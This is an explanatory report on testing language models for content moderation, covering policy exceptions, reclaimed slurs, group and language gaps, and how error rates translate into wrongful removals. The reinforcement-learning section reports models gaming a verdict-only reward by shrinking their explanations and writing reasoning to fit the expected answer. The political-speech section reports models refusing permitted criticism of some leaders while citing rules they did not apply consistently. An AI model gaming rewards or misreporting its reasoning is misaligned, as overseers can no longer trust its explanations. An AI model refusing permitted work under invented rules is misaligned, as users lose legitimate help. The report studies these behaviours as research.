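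Exceptions are also difficult for newer models. *SafePyramid* (Zhang, He and colleagues, 2026) gave models policies averaging about 20 rules each and asked them to name every rule that a chatbot conversation had broken. GPT-5.5, the best of the 15 models, named exactly the right set in 54.0% of cases when each rule was independent of the others. This fell to 35.3% when some rules were exceptions to others or applied only under certain conditions, and to 12.9% when the policy also used invented concepts that the model could not have seen in training.

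These scores are lower than the accuracy on individual rules, because a single mistake makes the whole set count as wrong. If errors on different rules are independent, getting 54% of the sets right requires about 97% accuracy on each of 20 rules, and getting 35.3% right requires about 95%. But the drop matters for content moderation, because difficult cases often depend on exceptions.

### Several violations at once, and rules that change

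*GMP* (Dong, She and colleagues, March 2026) presents a benchmark that tests two related skills on text from public datasets. The first is finding every violation in a text. Of 1,400 texts, 980 contain violations, and 81% of those contain more than one. Gemini 2.5 Pro had an F1 of 0.79 with all 12 categories pooled, but only 0.54 when each category counted equally. The pooled score mostly reflects common violations such as insults (575 texts), while the equal-weight score counts drug abuse (34 texts) as much as insults.

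Missing a post's second violation may not matter if the platform would remove the post anyway, but it does if the penalty depends on which rule the user broke or if the platform permits what the model noticed.

The second skill is adapting to different rules. Models judged the same 2,000 texts under four sets of rules, each of which permits anything it doesn't forbid:

| Setting | What the rules forbid |
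|---|---|
| Comments on a news livestream | Hate based on nationality, sexual orientation or religion; discrimination based on class; immoral behaviour |
| Live chat at an esports event | Hate based on sexual orientation or religion; insults based on gender; discrimination based on disability |
| Reviews on a shopping site | All insults; immoral behaviour; hate based on nationality or sexual orientation |
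| Discussion on a coding site | All hate; prejudice based on gender or nationality; insults about appearance |

If someone sincerely wrote "go back where you came from, you cockroach", the livestream rules would probably forbid it as hate based on nationality, but the esports rules would permit it. So under the esports rules, it doesn't matter whether the writer of the bus post is quoting someone.

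Absolute scores were modest. Claude Sonnet 4, for instance, averaged an F1 of 0.61 across the four settings, and adding two worked examples to the prompt raised it to 0.66. Dong and colleagues conclude that models fall back on their safety training when a rule permits offensive language. Their main example is GPT-4.1, whose precision was 72% on the shopping rules but 51% on the esports rules.

That comparison doesn't establish the cause, because precision also depends on how common violations are. The shopping rules forbid all general insults, which alone appear in 30% of the texts, while the categories that the esports rules forbid appear in at most a quarter of the texts. If 40% of texts broke the shopping rules and 20% broke the esports rules, a model with 72% precision on the first set would have 49% on the second, even if it caught the same share of violations and wrongly flagged the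 same share of permitted texts. Counting how often a model changes its verdict on texts that one set of rules forbids and another permits could settle the question, but the published results cover each set separately.

*GMP* also probably favours three of the models it tests, DeepSeek-V3.1, Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-4o, because they supplied its labels. Human experts decided a label only when all three disagreed.

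The evidence is mixed on whether models should reason at length before answering. Dong and colleagues recommend turning reasoning off, which made DeepSeek-V3.1 seven times faster and raised its equal-weight F1 on multiple violations from 0.47 to 0.57. But this lowered the model's score on changing rules from 0.65 to 0.60, and Li and colleagues found that reasoning helped Qwen detect a deleted rule. A platform should test both settings on its own policy.

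### Whether written rules are enough

Neumann and colleagues argued in July 2026 that even a model that applied every written rule faithfully would not replace what moderators do, because moderation is also a way for a community to govern itself. Moderators discuss edge cases, hear appeals and adjust the rules as the community's norms change. Volunteers who stop applying the rules gradually lose the expertise they need to revise them. A community might also reword its rules to suit the model, or keep the prompt secret so that users can't get around it, and its norms would then depend partly on what the software can handle.

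Chakrabarti and colleagues, who built the CoPE model, made the opposing case in December 2025. They argue that only a tiny fraction of posts on a large platform merit careful deliberation, and that the rest require a faithful reading of exact rules. If a model can read rules faithfully, moderation becomes a problem of writing policy, and many more people can write a policy than train a classifier. Small communities could then enforce their own standards instead of adopting a large company's.

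The two positions describe different kinds of moderation, so they conflict less than they seem to. A volunteer who moderates a forum for its own members has much more community practice to lose than a contractor who has to follow a strict rulebook. Neumann and colleagues' warning is persuasive for such forums, though they don't measure how much expertise volunteers would lose.

CoPE's results are also evidence mainly about rules that leave little to interpret. The researchers aimed for policies clear enough that independent readers would reach nearly the same verdicts, and they left out criteria that require inferring an author's intentions, which excludes the exception that the bus post depends on. On their own tests, CoPE had an F1 of 91% for hate speech, compared with 87% for GPT-4o, but only 73% for harassment. On an outside hate-speech dataset, CoPE and GPT-4o both scored 84%, but two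 guard models with fixed categories scored 82% and 83%, so the test provides little evidence of the ability to read a new policy.

More detailed rules sometimes help, as they did with Bluesky posts in *Can Foundation Models Moderate Online Content?*, but Chance and Chang found that adding definitions did not fix models' judgements of reclaimed slurs.

### Why training does not easily fix this

Developers often improve a model's reasoning through reinforcement learning, which rewards the model for correct answers. This works well for programming and mathematics, where software can check the answer and often the steps. In *Scaling Reinforcement Learning for Content Moderation with Large Language Models*, Liu, Lu and colleagues (2025) tested the method on three moderation tasks at Meta and pointed out that moderation has no equivalent "safety compiler". Software can check whether the model's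 final verdict matches a human label, but not whether the model interpreted the policy correctly in reaching it.

When the reward depended on the final verdict, models learned to exploit it. Their explanations shrank from about 250 words to fewer than 50, until some were little more than "true" or "false". The rate of factual errors appeared to improve only because shorter explanations contained fewer claims to check. The models also increasingly wrote explanations to fit the expected verdict instead of working from the post and the policy. Models that were first trained on example explanations kept the format tidy but made more unsupported claims.

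Liu and colleagues partly fixed the problem by also rewarding a suitable length, the right format and sound reasoning. They scored the reasoning against a checklist, using either a language model or human annotations. On one task, the F1 of Qwen3 8B rose from 0.49 to 0.61, but the margins of error overlap (0.41 to 0.58 before, 0.51 to 0.71 after). Even after the improvement, 46% of the posts the model flagged were permitted under the policy. When a language model applies the checklist, the developer also has to check whether that model understands the policy. Meta doesn't name the three tasks, and the only example checklist question is about comparing profile pictures, so the results may not apply to judgements about intent.

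Another approach is to train the model on examples it can't reliably label without using the policy. Chakrabarti and colleagues wrote up to 25 versions of a policy, from very permissive to very strict, and trained CoPE on the same posts with different labels under different versions, so that the post alone didn't predict the label. *SingGuard* (2026) describes a similar method, in which developers edit a rule and then relabel the same example. This may not require a large dataset, because Liu and colleagues found that reinforcement learning with a few hundred expert labels often matched ordinary training on tens of thousands.

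However, relabelling works only if the edited policy determines the new label. A developer who deletes the exception for quoted insults can relabel the bus post with confidence. With the exception in place, the label depends on whether the writer's intention is "clear", and the model can't learn that standard from examples until the policy team has decided which posts meet it.

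## Finding whose speech is misjudged

A model that makes few mistakes overall can still misjudge a small group's posts far more often than other posts. Suppose a platform tests two models on 10,000 permitted posts, 500 of which are in a minority dialect. Model A wrongly flags 12% of the dialect posts and 1% of the rest, for a total of 155. Model B wrongly flags 2% of both, for a total of 200. Model A has the lower overall false positive rate (1.55%, compared with 2%), but it wrongly flags dialect posts six times as often as model B.

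*MultiPRIDE at EVALITA 2026* (Ferrando, Draetta and colleagues, 2026) reports on a competition to detect posts in which LGBTQ+ people had reclaimed a slur. One team's system classified about 90% of the English test posts correctly, slightly fewer than if it had labelled every post as not reclaimed. It found only six of the 59 reclaimed posts.

### Breaking results down by group

"Group" can mean the people a post is about, the people who write it, or everyone who posts in a language or holds a political view. It is usually easy to tell from the text which people a post is about. It is harder to tell which group a writer belongs to, because platforms often don't know their users' ethnicity or sexuality and have good reasons not to ask. *Challenges in Automated Debiasing for Toxic Language Detection* (2021), which studied older classifiers that associated African American English with toxicity,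 estimated each tweet's dialect from its wording. Such estimates will be wrong about some individuals but can still reveal a large gap between groups.

For each group, the tester needs the false positive rate on permitted posts and the recall on violations. Precision is less suitable for comparing groups because it also varies with how common violations are in each group.

Testers need to sample small groups deliberately, because error rates estimated from few posts are imprecise. If a model wrongly flags ten of a group's 100 permitted posts, the true rate of wrongful flags could plausibly be from about 6% to 17%. Testers should also choose which groups to compare before they see the results. If a model treats 20 groups equally well, on average one will still look significantly different by chance at the usual 5% level.

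A swap test needs fewer posts. The tester changes only the group a sentence mentions. In the post about the insult on the bus, the writer could say they came from Poland in one version and Somalia in another. Under a policy that protects all nationalities equally, both versions should get the same verdict.

Language models show gaps between groups, as older classifiers do. Selvaganapathy and Nasim (2026), in *Confident, Calibrated, or Complicit*, found large differences in how well language models detected hate speech against different groups, and all the models had trouble with irony. Models with ordinary safety training were right 69.0% of the time overall, compared with 64.1% for "uncensored" versions. Machlovi, Saleki and colleagues (2026), in *GuardEval*, provide much weaker evidence about implicit bias. Their own model scored 0.83, compared with 0.64 for OpenAI's moderation system,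 but they had trained it on the benchmark's data.

### Reclaimed slurs

The audit that Chance and Chang published in November 2026 examines one kind of misjudged speech, the use of reclaimed slurs. It uses 300 English posts, 100 for each of three slurs: the n-word for Black people, the f-word for gay men and the b-word for women. At least five members of the relevant community labelled each post. The audit counts a use as reclaimed if the majority saw it as expressing pride or closeness within the group, and as derogatory otherwise. About 59% of the posts were reclaimed.

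Chance and Chang tested four general-purpose models (GPT-4o, Llama 3.1 8B, Gemma 2 9B and WildChat) and four moderation systems (Omni-Moderation, Llama Guard 3, ShieldGemma and WildGuard), with Perspective as an older baseline. The eight language-model systems date from 2024, so the audit is weak evidence of what the best models can do now.

None of the models agreed well with the community majority, with kappa ranging from −0.10 to 0.30 across the three slurs. General-purpose models did not consistently beat the moderation systems. WildGuard did worst, flagging every reclaimed post and nearly every derogatory one. Llama Guard 3 also often flagged reclaimed uses of the n-word and f-word.

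Chance and Chang conclude that all the systems fail most on language reclaimed within Black communities. But the annotators also disagreed most about the n-word. In *IYKYK (But AI Doesn't)*, Chance, Pattichis and colleagues (2026) collected the labels from 21 people recruited through networks for Black, queer and female AI researchers. They measured the annotators' agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, which, like kappa, is 0 when agreement is no better than chance and 1 when everyone agrees.

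| Slur | Agreement among annotators (alpha) | Systems' agreement with the majority (kappa) | Rough kappa for one more community member |
|---|---|---|---|
| b-word | 0.21 | Highest of the three | 0.3 |
| f-word | 0.15 | Positive or negative, depending on the model family | 0.2 |
| n-word | 0.06 | Negative for nearly all; 0.04 for Llama 3.1 | 0.1 |

The last column estimates how well another member of the community would match a majority of five, assuming annotators agreed about reclamation as much as they did about the survey's questions in general. On the n-word, even another Black reader would probably get a kappa of only about 0.1. With 100 posts, a measured kappa can easily be off by 0.2 in either direction, so the audit can't show that the models judge uses of the n-word worse than a community member would.

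The result for WildGuard is much firmer, since a system that flags nearly everything is failing whoever is right about the disputed posts. (Its developers built it to screen requests to chatbots, so the audit shows that it is unsuitable for this job, not that it fails at its own.)

Slurs are hard to moderate partly because their meaning depends on who is using them. Chance and colleagues asked annotators whether they would report each post if its author belonged to the group the slur targets, and whether they would if the author didn't. For the n-word and f-word, Perspective's scores were closer to the answers about outsiders. A site that relied on Perspective was therefore more likely to treat Black or gay users who posted these words as outsiders.

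### What definitions changed

Chance and Chang also ran the test with definitions of "reclaimed" and "derogatory" in the prompt. The definitions raised F1 for finding reclaimed uses by 0.11 to 0.27 for GPT-4o, Omni-Moderation, Gemma 2 and ShieldGemma, but lowered it for Llama 3.1 and WildChat. Only GPT-4o and Omni-Moderation, when given definitions, were right more often than a program that called every post reclaimed. The Omni-Moderation result needs some caution, because the paper describes the system as returning scores but also reports written explanations from it, and doesn't fully explain how they were obtained.

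ShieldGemma improved mostly by becoming more lenient. When the researchers added a sentence to its hate speech policy saying that reclaimed language is not a violation, its F1 rose from 0.45 to 0.64, but calling every post reclaimed would have given 0.74. Its estimated probability of a violation fell by an average of 0.13 for reclaimed uses and 0.06 for derogatory ones. For the n-word, the drops were almost equal (0.15 and 0.13). Greater leniency helps on a test where most uses are reclaimed, but it would let through more abuse.

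The definitions had a clearer effect on the models' explanations, which began to repeat words from the prompt such as "camaraderie" and "identity". "Reclamatory", another word from the prompt, became the most characteristic term in explanations of why a use of the n-word was *derogatory*. A platform that read only the explanations might overestimate how well the models had understood the definitions.

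The models also had to classify how each post used the slur, with eight categories including quotation, recollection, sarcasm and counterspeech. Definitions raised GPT-4o's accuracy from 35% to 40% and Gemma 2's from 25% to 41%, but lowered WildChat's from 28% to 5%. Some answers may have been unfairly marked wrong, because the categories overlap. The bus post, for example, is both a quotation and a recollection. Still, a model that often misses quotation will have trouble applying an exception for quoted insults.

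### A newer model in three languages

The MultiPRIDE competition provides some evidence about Claude 4.5 Haiku, a newer, small model from late 2025. The system that won the English contest used this model and added information about known reclaimed terms to the prompt. The same team also entered the system in the Spanish and Italian contests.

| Language | Reclaimed posts found | Precision of "reclaimed" verdicts | Agreement among annotators (alpha) |
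|---|---|---|---|
| English | 37% | 33% | 0.16 |
| Spanish | 91% | 41% | 0.30 |
| Italian | 69% | 64% | 0.60 |

The system missed most reclamation in English, but in Spanish it labelled many posts as reclamation when the annotators had not. An average over the three languages would hide these opposite errors. The system may have done worst in English because the annotators there agreed least and few of the posts were reclaimed. Italian was easier partly because some words, such as the altered spelling "forci", appeared only in reclaimed posts.

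These figures don't translate directly into wrongful removals, because posts in the "not reclaimed" class aren't necessarily hateful. Many contain words such as "trans" and "queer", which are often ordinary descriptions.

The organisers held a second contest in Italian and Spanish to test whether information about the author helps. Systems also received the author's profile text, and 15 of the 24 entries with scores in both contests did worse with it. Two teams blamed generic text, such as "Music lover", for obscuring the useful clues. A platform that wants to take a speaker's identity into account probably needs better evidence than a profile, and collecting it would raise privacy problems.

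Frontier models from late 2026 may do considerably better than any of these systems. A platform can check by running 300 posts through a model, which costs very little, though it should add recent posts from its own communities.

### One sentence, seven verdicts

Systems can also treat the same sentence differently. Fasching and Lelkes (2025), in *Model-Dependent Moderation*, compared OpenAI's and Mistral's moderation services, GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Mistral Large, DeepSeek V3 and Perspective. They built 1.3 million English sentences from templates such as "All [group] are [hateful phrase]", filling in 125 groups and sometimes adding a call to action. Because every group appeared with the same phrases, any difference in scores between groups had to come from the system. The table shows the average score, from 0 to 1, that six of the systems gave to hateful sentences about two of the groups.

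| System | "Woke people" | "Christians" |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral's moderation service | 0.94 | 0.97 |
| DeepSeek V3 | 0.65 | 0.71 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.54 | 0.64 |
| Perspective | 0.51 | 0.59 |
| GPT-4o | 0.46 | 0.59 |
| OpenAI's moderation service | 0.42 | 0.81 |

Comparing scores down a column is risky because the systems use different scales. OpenAI's service, for instance, flagged text that scored above about 0.40, while Mistral's flagged text above about 0.63. It is safer to compare one system's scores across a row. Perspective gave almost equal scores to attacks on Christians and the same attacks on "woke people", while OpenAI's service scored the attacks on Christians nearly twice as high.

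That gap may not be a mistake, because many policies protect religion but not political opinion. A model following such a policy should treat the two groups differently. Fasching and Lelkes deliberately gave the models no definition of hate speech, so they measured what each system classifies as hate speech by default. *Can Foundation Models Moderate Online Content?* found in its Bluesky tests that models given the same policy usually agree.

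The systems also disagreed about slurs in positive sentences, such as "All [slur] are great people". For a slur against Black people, Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored these sentences from 0.86 to nearly 1, while OpenAI's service scored them from 0.02 to 0.14. Claude apparently treated the word as harmful in any context, and OpenAI's service gave more weight to the friendly sentiment. A platform that bans slurs outright would prefer Claude's behaviour, but one that permits reclaimed use would have reason to worry about it.

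Mistral's service gave hate speech scores above 0.99 to positive sentences about members of the Ku Klux Klan. Fasching and Lelkes count these as false positives, but a platform that forbids praise for hate groups would consider them correct. Mistral Large often refused to score sentences containing slurs.

These 2025 scores are out of date because companies have since replaced the models, and the template sentences lack the context of real posts. A platform can still run the same kind of test on any new model, with its own policy added to the prompt.

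### When a platform changes model

Perspective's closure at the end of 2026 will force many sites to switch systems at the same time. A joke that was acceptable on one of these sites in December may be removed in January, although the written rules haven't changed. Users can't predict this, and a removal notice that cites the same rule won't explain it.

Overall accuracy is a poor guide to how many users a switch between models will affect. If the old and new models are each wrong on 5% of posts, their verdicts could differ on as many as 10%, because they may make entirely different mistakes. In that case, accuracy would stay at 95%, but the platform would wrongly punish a different set of people. If the old model's errors were spread evenly across communities and the new model's fell mainly on one, that community would see a sharp rise in errors even though overall accuracy hadn't changed.

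Before switching models, a platform should run the old and new ones on the same recent posts and have people review a sample of the changed verdicts, sorted by group and language. This takes less work than labelling a new random sample, since most posts will get the same verdict from both models. It can't find mistakes that the two models share, so the platform still needs an ordinary test.

### Languages other than English

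English dominates much of the available evidence. Singh and colleagues report that 97% of the Bluesky posts labelled "rude" in 2025 were in English, compared with 49% of those labelled for self-harm. A test built from those "rude" labels can provide very little evidence about insults in other languages, including whether Bluesky was missing them.

*When Does Hate Transfer?* (October 2026) trained Google's Gemma 4 to detect hate speech in 14 languages. With training data from the language being tested, the model scored 97 in English, 84 in Hindi and 78 in Bengali. The test sets differ by language, so some may be harder or contain more doubtful labels.

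Comparisons within a language avoid this problem. An older model, Gemma 3, had an F1 of 85 on Urdu posts when trained on Urdu, but only 53 when trained on English. When the researchers trained Gemma 4 on all 14 languages together, the average score fell by less than three points, but Persian and Malay each lost 12 points and English gained one. Training on clusters of languages that helped one another matched or improved the original score in every language. English scored 98 with both methods, so a developer who checked only English could not have told which method lowered scores in other languages.

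A detector can also have similar F1 scores across languages but make different kinds of errors in each. *Explain the Flag* (2026) tested hate speech detectors built on Claude and Llama in English, French and Greek. Both systems had lower precision in Greek because they flagged too many permitted texts, even though the Llama system's F1 was about the same in all three languages. Greek users would therefore be wrongly accused of hate speech more often.

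Some developers now publish results for each language. *Nemotron 3.5 Content Safety Moderator* (2026), a report on a guard model, does so to check whether its averages hide uneven coverage.

Translating the same cases into several languages is another way to look for gaps. *Progressive in Principle, Centrist in Practice* (2026) asked models how they would vote on Swiss ballot questions in German, French, Italian and Romansh. GPT-5.4 gave the same answer in all four languages on 97.9% of the questions, but a Mistral model did so on only 50.0%. Consistency therefore varies widely between models, but these weren't moderation cases, so the result doesn't show that GPT-5.4 judges posts equally well in every language. In a moderation test, native speakers should check the translations, because an insult may be much stronger in one language than another.

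### Political viewpoint

Political bias can enter through the prompt. *Ideology-Based LLMs for Content Moderation* (2025) told models to adopt left-wing or right-wing personas before judging abuse aimed at political groups. With a left-wing persona, Llama 3.1 8B flagged more abuse of every group. Two larger models, Llama 3.1 70B and Qwen2.5 32B, became more sensitive to abuse aimed at their persona's own side. Few platforms would give a moderator a political persona, but the results are a reason to test any description of the moderator's character in the prompt. The experiment doesn't measure which way the models lean without a persona.

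A July 2026 test found a different political pattern in what models will write. For the Oversight Board's *Are LLMs Stifling Political Speech?* (2026), researchers asked ten models from Anthropic, DeepSeek, Google, Meta and OpenAI for flyers and poems criticising governments and leaders around the world. The models refused 34% of requests about countries that the non-governmental organisation Freedom House rates as restricting speech, compared with 14% for countries it rates as permissive. The researchers sent the requests from Australia, so the law where the user was does not by itself explain the difference.

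Some refusals cited rules that the models didn't apply consistently. When asked about Saudi Arabia's crown prince, a model might reply that it never criticised named leaders, then write a flyer attacking Donald Trump or King Charles. Gemini 3 Pro declined to criticise the King of Thailand and mentioned the country's law against insulting the monarchy. The Oversight Board warns that such explanations don't reliably show why a model refused. It used only a few prompts and could not determine the cause, which might be deliberate restrictions, biased training data or caution about the safety of protesters.

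The test measures what models will write, not how they moderate. A model that refuses to write a flyer against the Thai king may still correctly allow someone else's post with the same message, so the figures can't be used to estimate how many critics a moderation model would silence. But they are a good reason to check whether the same reluctance affects its moderation decisions. A tester could take posts that criticise a leader in terms the policy permits, make two versions of each, one about the King of Thailand and one about King Charles, and count how often the model flags only one of the two.

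## Turning error rates into wrong removals and missed posts

An error rate shows how often a model misjudges posts. To work out how many people those mistakes affect, a platform also needs to know how many posts the model will read and what share of them break the rules.

### The share of flags that are correct

The violations that a model flags make up prevalence × recall of all posts. The permitted posts that it flags make up (1 − prevalence) × false positive rate. Precision is the first quantity divided by the sum of the two:

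> precision = (prevalence × recall) ÷ (prevalence × recall + (1 − prevalence) × false positive rate)

In ModerationBench's random sample of Bluesky posts, 2.7% were violations, and Gemini 3.5 Flash had a recall of 0.67 and a precision of 0.55. Solving the formula for the false positive rate gives only 1.5%. A million such posts would divide up like this:

| | Gemini flags | Gemini passes |
|---|---|---|
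| 27,000 violations | 18,100 | 8,900 |
| 973,000 permitted posts | 14,800 | 958,200 |

(Without video posts, prevalence falls to 2.4% and the number of wrong flags to about 13,000.)

Gemini's accuracy here is 97.6%, compared with 97.3% for a system that flags nothing. The two are close because each wrong flag lowers accuracy as much as each correct flag raises it, and Gemini wrongly flags nearly as many posts as it catches violations.

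The same calculation is quicker in odds. Before Gemini reads a post, the odds that it is a violation are 27 to 973, or about 1 to 36. A flag multiplies those odds by recall ÷ false positive rate, which is about 44. The odds become 44 to 36, or 55%. Where violations are rarer, the same multiplication starts from a lower point:

| Prevalence | Correct flags per million posts | Wrong flags per million posts | Precision |
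|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 67,000 | 13,700 | 83% |
| 2.7% | 18,100 | 14,800 | 55% |
| 1% | 6,700 | 15,100 | 31% |
| 0.29% | 1,900 | 15,200 | 11% |

The last row uses the prevalence of hate speech on Twitter. For *The Enforcement and Feasibility of Hate Speech Moderation*, Tonneau, Thurgood and colleagues (2026) asked trained native speakers to label 540,000 tweets from one day in September 2022. On average across eight languages, 0.29% were hateful. That rate comes to about 225,000 hateful tweets a day, and a typical user would see one roughly every two days.

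None of the classifiers they tested combined high precision with high recall at any threshold, and GPT-5.1 had high recall only when its precision was very low. Most false alarms were tweets that were offensive but didn't attack a protected group, and others quoted hateful language, as the bus post does. At Twitter's prevalence, a model with Gemini's recall could keep a precision of 55% only if it wrongly flagged no more than about one permitted post in 630, instead of one in 66.

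### What 27 violations can show

The sample contained only 27 violations, so Gemini's true recall could be between 0.48 and 0.81, and it could miss between 5,100 and 14,000 violations per million posts. It could also wrongly flag between 8,000 and 22,000 posts per million. Violations could make up between 1.9% and 3.9% of posts. These 95% ranges account for chance in which posts the researchers drew, but not for mistakes in the labels.

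A platform can get more information from the same amount of labelling by sampling more of the posts that are likely to be violations, then correcting its estimates for the oversampling. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling* (Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that has done this daily at Pinterest for over a year.

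Suppose a classifier rates 50,000 of a million posts as risky. A tester labels 1,000 of the risky posts and finds 400 violations, then labels 1,000 of the other 950,000 and finds seven. Each risky post in the sample stands for 50 posts and each of the others for 950, so the estimate is 400 × 50 + 7 × 950 = 26,650 violations, or 2.7% of the million posts. The tester now has 407 violations to test a model on, compared with about 53 from 2,000 random posts. The seven matter a great deal because they represent the violations that existing tools miss. Finding four or 11 instead would have changed the estimate to 2.4% or 3.0%.

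Labelling mistakes also matter more when violations are rare. Pinterest uses a language model to label a sample of posts, and measures prevalence as the share of views that go to violations, so widely seen posts count for more. Suppose 0.1% of views go to violations, and the model catches 90% of these but wrongly flags 0.1% of the rest. Measured prevalence will be 0.19%, nearly twice the true figure, and about half of the views counted as violations will be of permitted posts.

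If the platform knows the labeller's error rates, it can correct the estimate by subtracting the false positive rate and dividing the result by recall minus the false positive rate. Here that gives (0.19% − 0.1%) ÷ (0.9 − 0.001), or 0.1%. Dobi and colleagues recommend the correction once the false positive rate reaches about a tenth of measured prevalence.

### How costs set the threshold

If a model estimates the probability *p* that a post is a violation, the platform can decide how high *p* must be before it removes the post. Suppose a wrongful removal is four times as bad as a missed violation. The expected harm is then *p* if the platform leaves the post up and 4 × (1 − *p*) if it removes it. Removal is the better choice when *p* is greater than 4 × (1 − *p*), which means when *p* is above 0.8.

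In general, the threshold is the harm of a wrongful removal divided by the sum of the harms of a wrongful removal and a miss. It is 0.5 if the errors are equally bad and 0.2 if a miss is four times as bad as a wrongful removal. Two platforms with the same policy and model could therefore treat the bus post differently. If the model estimated a 0.6 probability of a violation, a platform that considered the errors equally bad would remove the post, while one that considered a wrongful removal four times as bad as a miss would keep it.

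If a wrongful removal is four times as bad as a miss, removing everything Gemini flags would be worse than removing nothing. Per million posts, it would prevent 18,100 misses but add 14,800 wrongful removals, which are as bad as 59,200 misses. Removing all the flagged posts is better than removing none only if a wrongful removal is less than about 1.2 times as bad as a miss. Bluesky mostly labels posts instead of removing them, so a wrong flag there probably does much less harm. Some of Gemini's flags may also be well above 80% certain. ModerationBench asked models to rate their confidence from 1 to 5, but a platform would have to check how often each rating was right before treating it as a probability.

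When a model returns only a verdict, with no score to set a threshold on, changing the prompt can still reduce misses at the expense of more wrong flags. On ModerationBench's random posts, Gemma 4 caught six more violations but wrongly flagged 26 more posts when typical examples replaced the detailed policy in its prompt. That exchange is worthwhile only if a miss is more than 4.3 times as bad as a wrong flag.

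Existing thresholds may not reflect anyone's judgement of how bad each kind of error is. According to *Can Foundation Models Moderate Online Content?*, Bluesky labels an image as self-harm when its classifier, Hive, gives a score of at least 0.96, and as porn when the score for sexual activity is at least 0.90. If those scores were true probabilities, the thresholds would imply that a wrong label was 24 times as bad as a miss for self-harm and nine times as bad for porn. There is no obvious reason why Bluesky would be so much more willing to miss images of self-harm than porn. More likely, the scores aren't true probabilities, or nobody set the thresholds by weighing wrong labels against misses.

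No test can show that the right ratio is four to one. The two errors mostly harm different people. A wrongful removal silences the author and may put a strike on the account, while a missed violation harms the people it attacks and those who have to read it. Someone driven off a platform by abuse might choose a very different ratio from someone who lost an account for quoting abuse, even if they agreed on the facts.

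The ratio should also depend on the rule, since missing a credible threat is far worse than missing a crude joke. A platform that uses one threshold for every rule is still choosing how to weigh these errors, and it should be able to explain its choice.

### Meta's one wrong removal in ten

Meta's *Integrity Reports, Third Quarter 2025* (2025) allows a similar calculation. Of the hundreds of billions of pieces of content on Facebook and Instagram, Meta removed less than 1%, and its mistaken removals made up less than 0.1% of all content. Its precision was just over 90% on Facebook and 87% on Instagram, so by its own account about one removal in ten was a mistake.

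Both figures describe the same mistakes, but the 0.1% divides them by everything people posted, almost all of which nobody would have considered removing.

Meta counted more than 36.5 million wrongful removals on Facebook and 16.2 million on Instagram that quarter, according to Nightingale in *Meta touts reduction in policy enforcement mistakes*. Together that is more than half a million a day. The counts are consistent with the percentages, since at 90% precision on Facebook and 87% on Instagram they work out to about 490 million total removals, or roughly a quarter of 1% of 200 billion posts.

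Precision averaged around 91% on Facebook and 92% on Instagram at the end of the first half of 2026, according to Meta's *Community Standards Enforcement Report* (2026). The share of removals that were wrong therefore barely changed on Facebook but fell from nearly 13% to about 8% on Instagram.

Meta's *Precision* (2025) explains how the company calculates these figures. Meta samples content it has acted on, in several languages, and has people label each item again as violating or not. Sometimes two people label the same item, and a third decides if they disagree. Meta then calculates a 95% range for the share of its actions that were correct. The measurement covers "the majority" of its enforcement.

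Mistakes in this second round of labelling affect the result. If Meta's true precision were 91% and its labellers misjudged 5% of items in each direction, measured precision would be about 87%. Changes in labelling can also affect Meta's prevalence figures, although Meta says that labelling mistakes typically don't affect the measurement. The measured share of Instagram views that were of nudity and sexual activity rose from 0.06–0.07% to 0.09–0.11% in late 2025. Meta's *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* (2026) attributes this rise to changes in how it trained reviewers and organised their work. Changes in labelling could also explain some of Instagram's improvement in precision.

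Meta also announced in March 2026 that its next reports would reflect the use of AI to measure prevalence. The next one showed nudity on Facebook falling from 0.10–0.11% of views to 0.07–0.08%, which Meta credits to language models that closed gaps in enforcement. This is plausible, but prevalence is so low that a new labeller with a false positive rate 0.03 percentage points lower would produce the same fall without any change in what users saw.

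### What precision leaves out

An overall precision figure mostly reflects the most common kind of removal. Meta's *False Positive Volume* (2025) reports that Facebook acts on hundreds of millions of pieces of spam each quarter, but on fewer than 10 million pieces of content for violence and incitement. If it removed 200 million pieces of spam with 92% precision and eight million posts for violence with 60% precision, overall precision would be 90.8%. Even though four in ten of the removals for violence would be wrong, correcting all of them would raise overall precision only to 92.3%.

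Meta measures precision separately for each kind of harm when it counts wrongful removals, and uses broader averages where it has too few samples. A platform that wants to show how well it handles hate speech or threats should publish those separate figures.

Precision also doesn't measure how many violations are missed. Meta's *Cross-Policy Data* lists the number of removals, their precision and the number of wrongful removals as its three overall measures, but not recall. The prevalence figures give some information about misses, but they count views of the violations that remained up, and Meta removes many posts before anyone sees them. For rare violations, Meta can estimate only an upper limit on prevalence.

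A platform can raise its precision by removing only the clearest violations. Meta loosened its rules and enforcement in January 2025, and later reported in *Integrity Reports, First Quarter 2025* (2025) that mistakes in the United States had halved while prevalence stayed largely unchanged for most problems. But automated detection of bullying and harassment fell by 12%, according to Social Media Today, and Meta attributed part of the fall to scaling back automation where false positives were high. Whether this was an improvement depends on how many real cases Meta stopped catching and how serious they were.

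Measuring missed posts directly requires a random sample of all posts on the platform, including those it left up. Tonneau and colleagues had such a sample for Twitter, though only 706 of its 240,000 tweets were hateful. About 80% of the hateful tweets were still online five months after posting. Hateful tweets were only slightly more likely than ordinary tweets to have disappeared, so Twitter's moderation can't account for most of the disappearances. A company could leave this much hate speech up and still report high precision.

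Finally, a removal counts as correct if Meta's labellers agree with it. A labeller who saw only one image of the Argentine poem, as the moderator did, would probably have agreed with its removal. Labellers can detect such mistakes only if they have the context that the moderator lacked.

### Errors that repeat

Two systems with the same precision can spread their mistakes differently across users. Suppose 1,000 people each write ten posts a year that repeat an insult to condemn it, and a platform wrongly removes 1,000 of the 10,000 posts. If the mistakes are occasional slips by thousands of reviewers, about a third of the writers lose no posts, most of the others lose one or two, and hardly anyone loses five. If a single model makes the decisions and always misreads the way 100 of these people write, those 100 lose all ten posts and the other 900 lose none. On a platform that suspends accounts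 after several strikes, the 100 would probably also lose their accounts.

Appeals also work less well against a repeated error. A second reviewer who makes independent mistakes 10% of the time would uphold only 100 of the 1,000 wrongful removals. If the same model reviews the appeals with the same posts and policy, it will probably uphold nearly all 1,000. Human errors are not fully independent either, since reviewers share a rulebook and training, but thousands of reviewers are unlikely to all misread the same phrase in the same way.

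Using a second model for appeals helps only if the two models make different mistakes. Suppose the second model has Gemini's error rates and the platform removes a post only if both flag it. If the two models' errors were independent, precision would rise from 55% to 98%. If the second model instead confirmed 90% of Gemini's correct flags and half of its wrong ones, precision would rise only to 69%.

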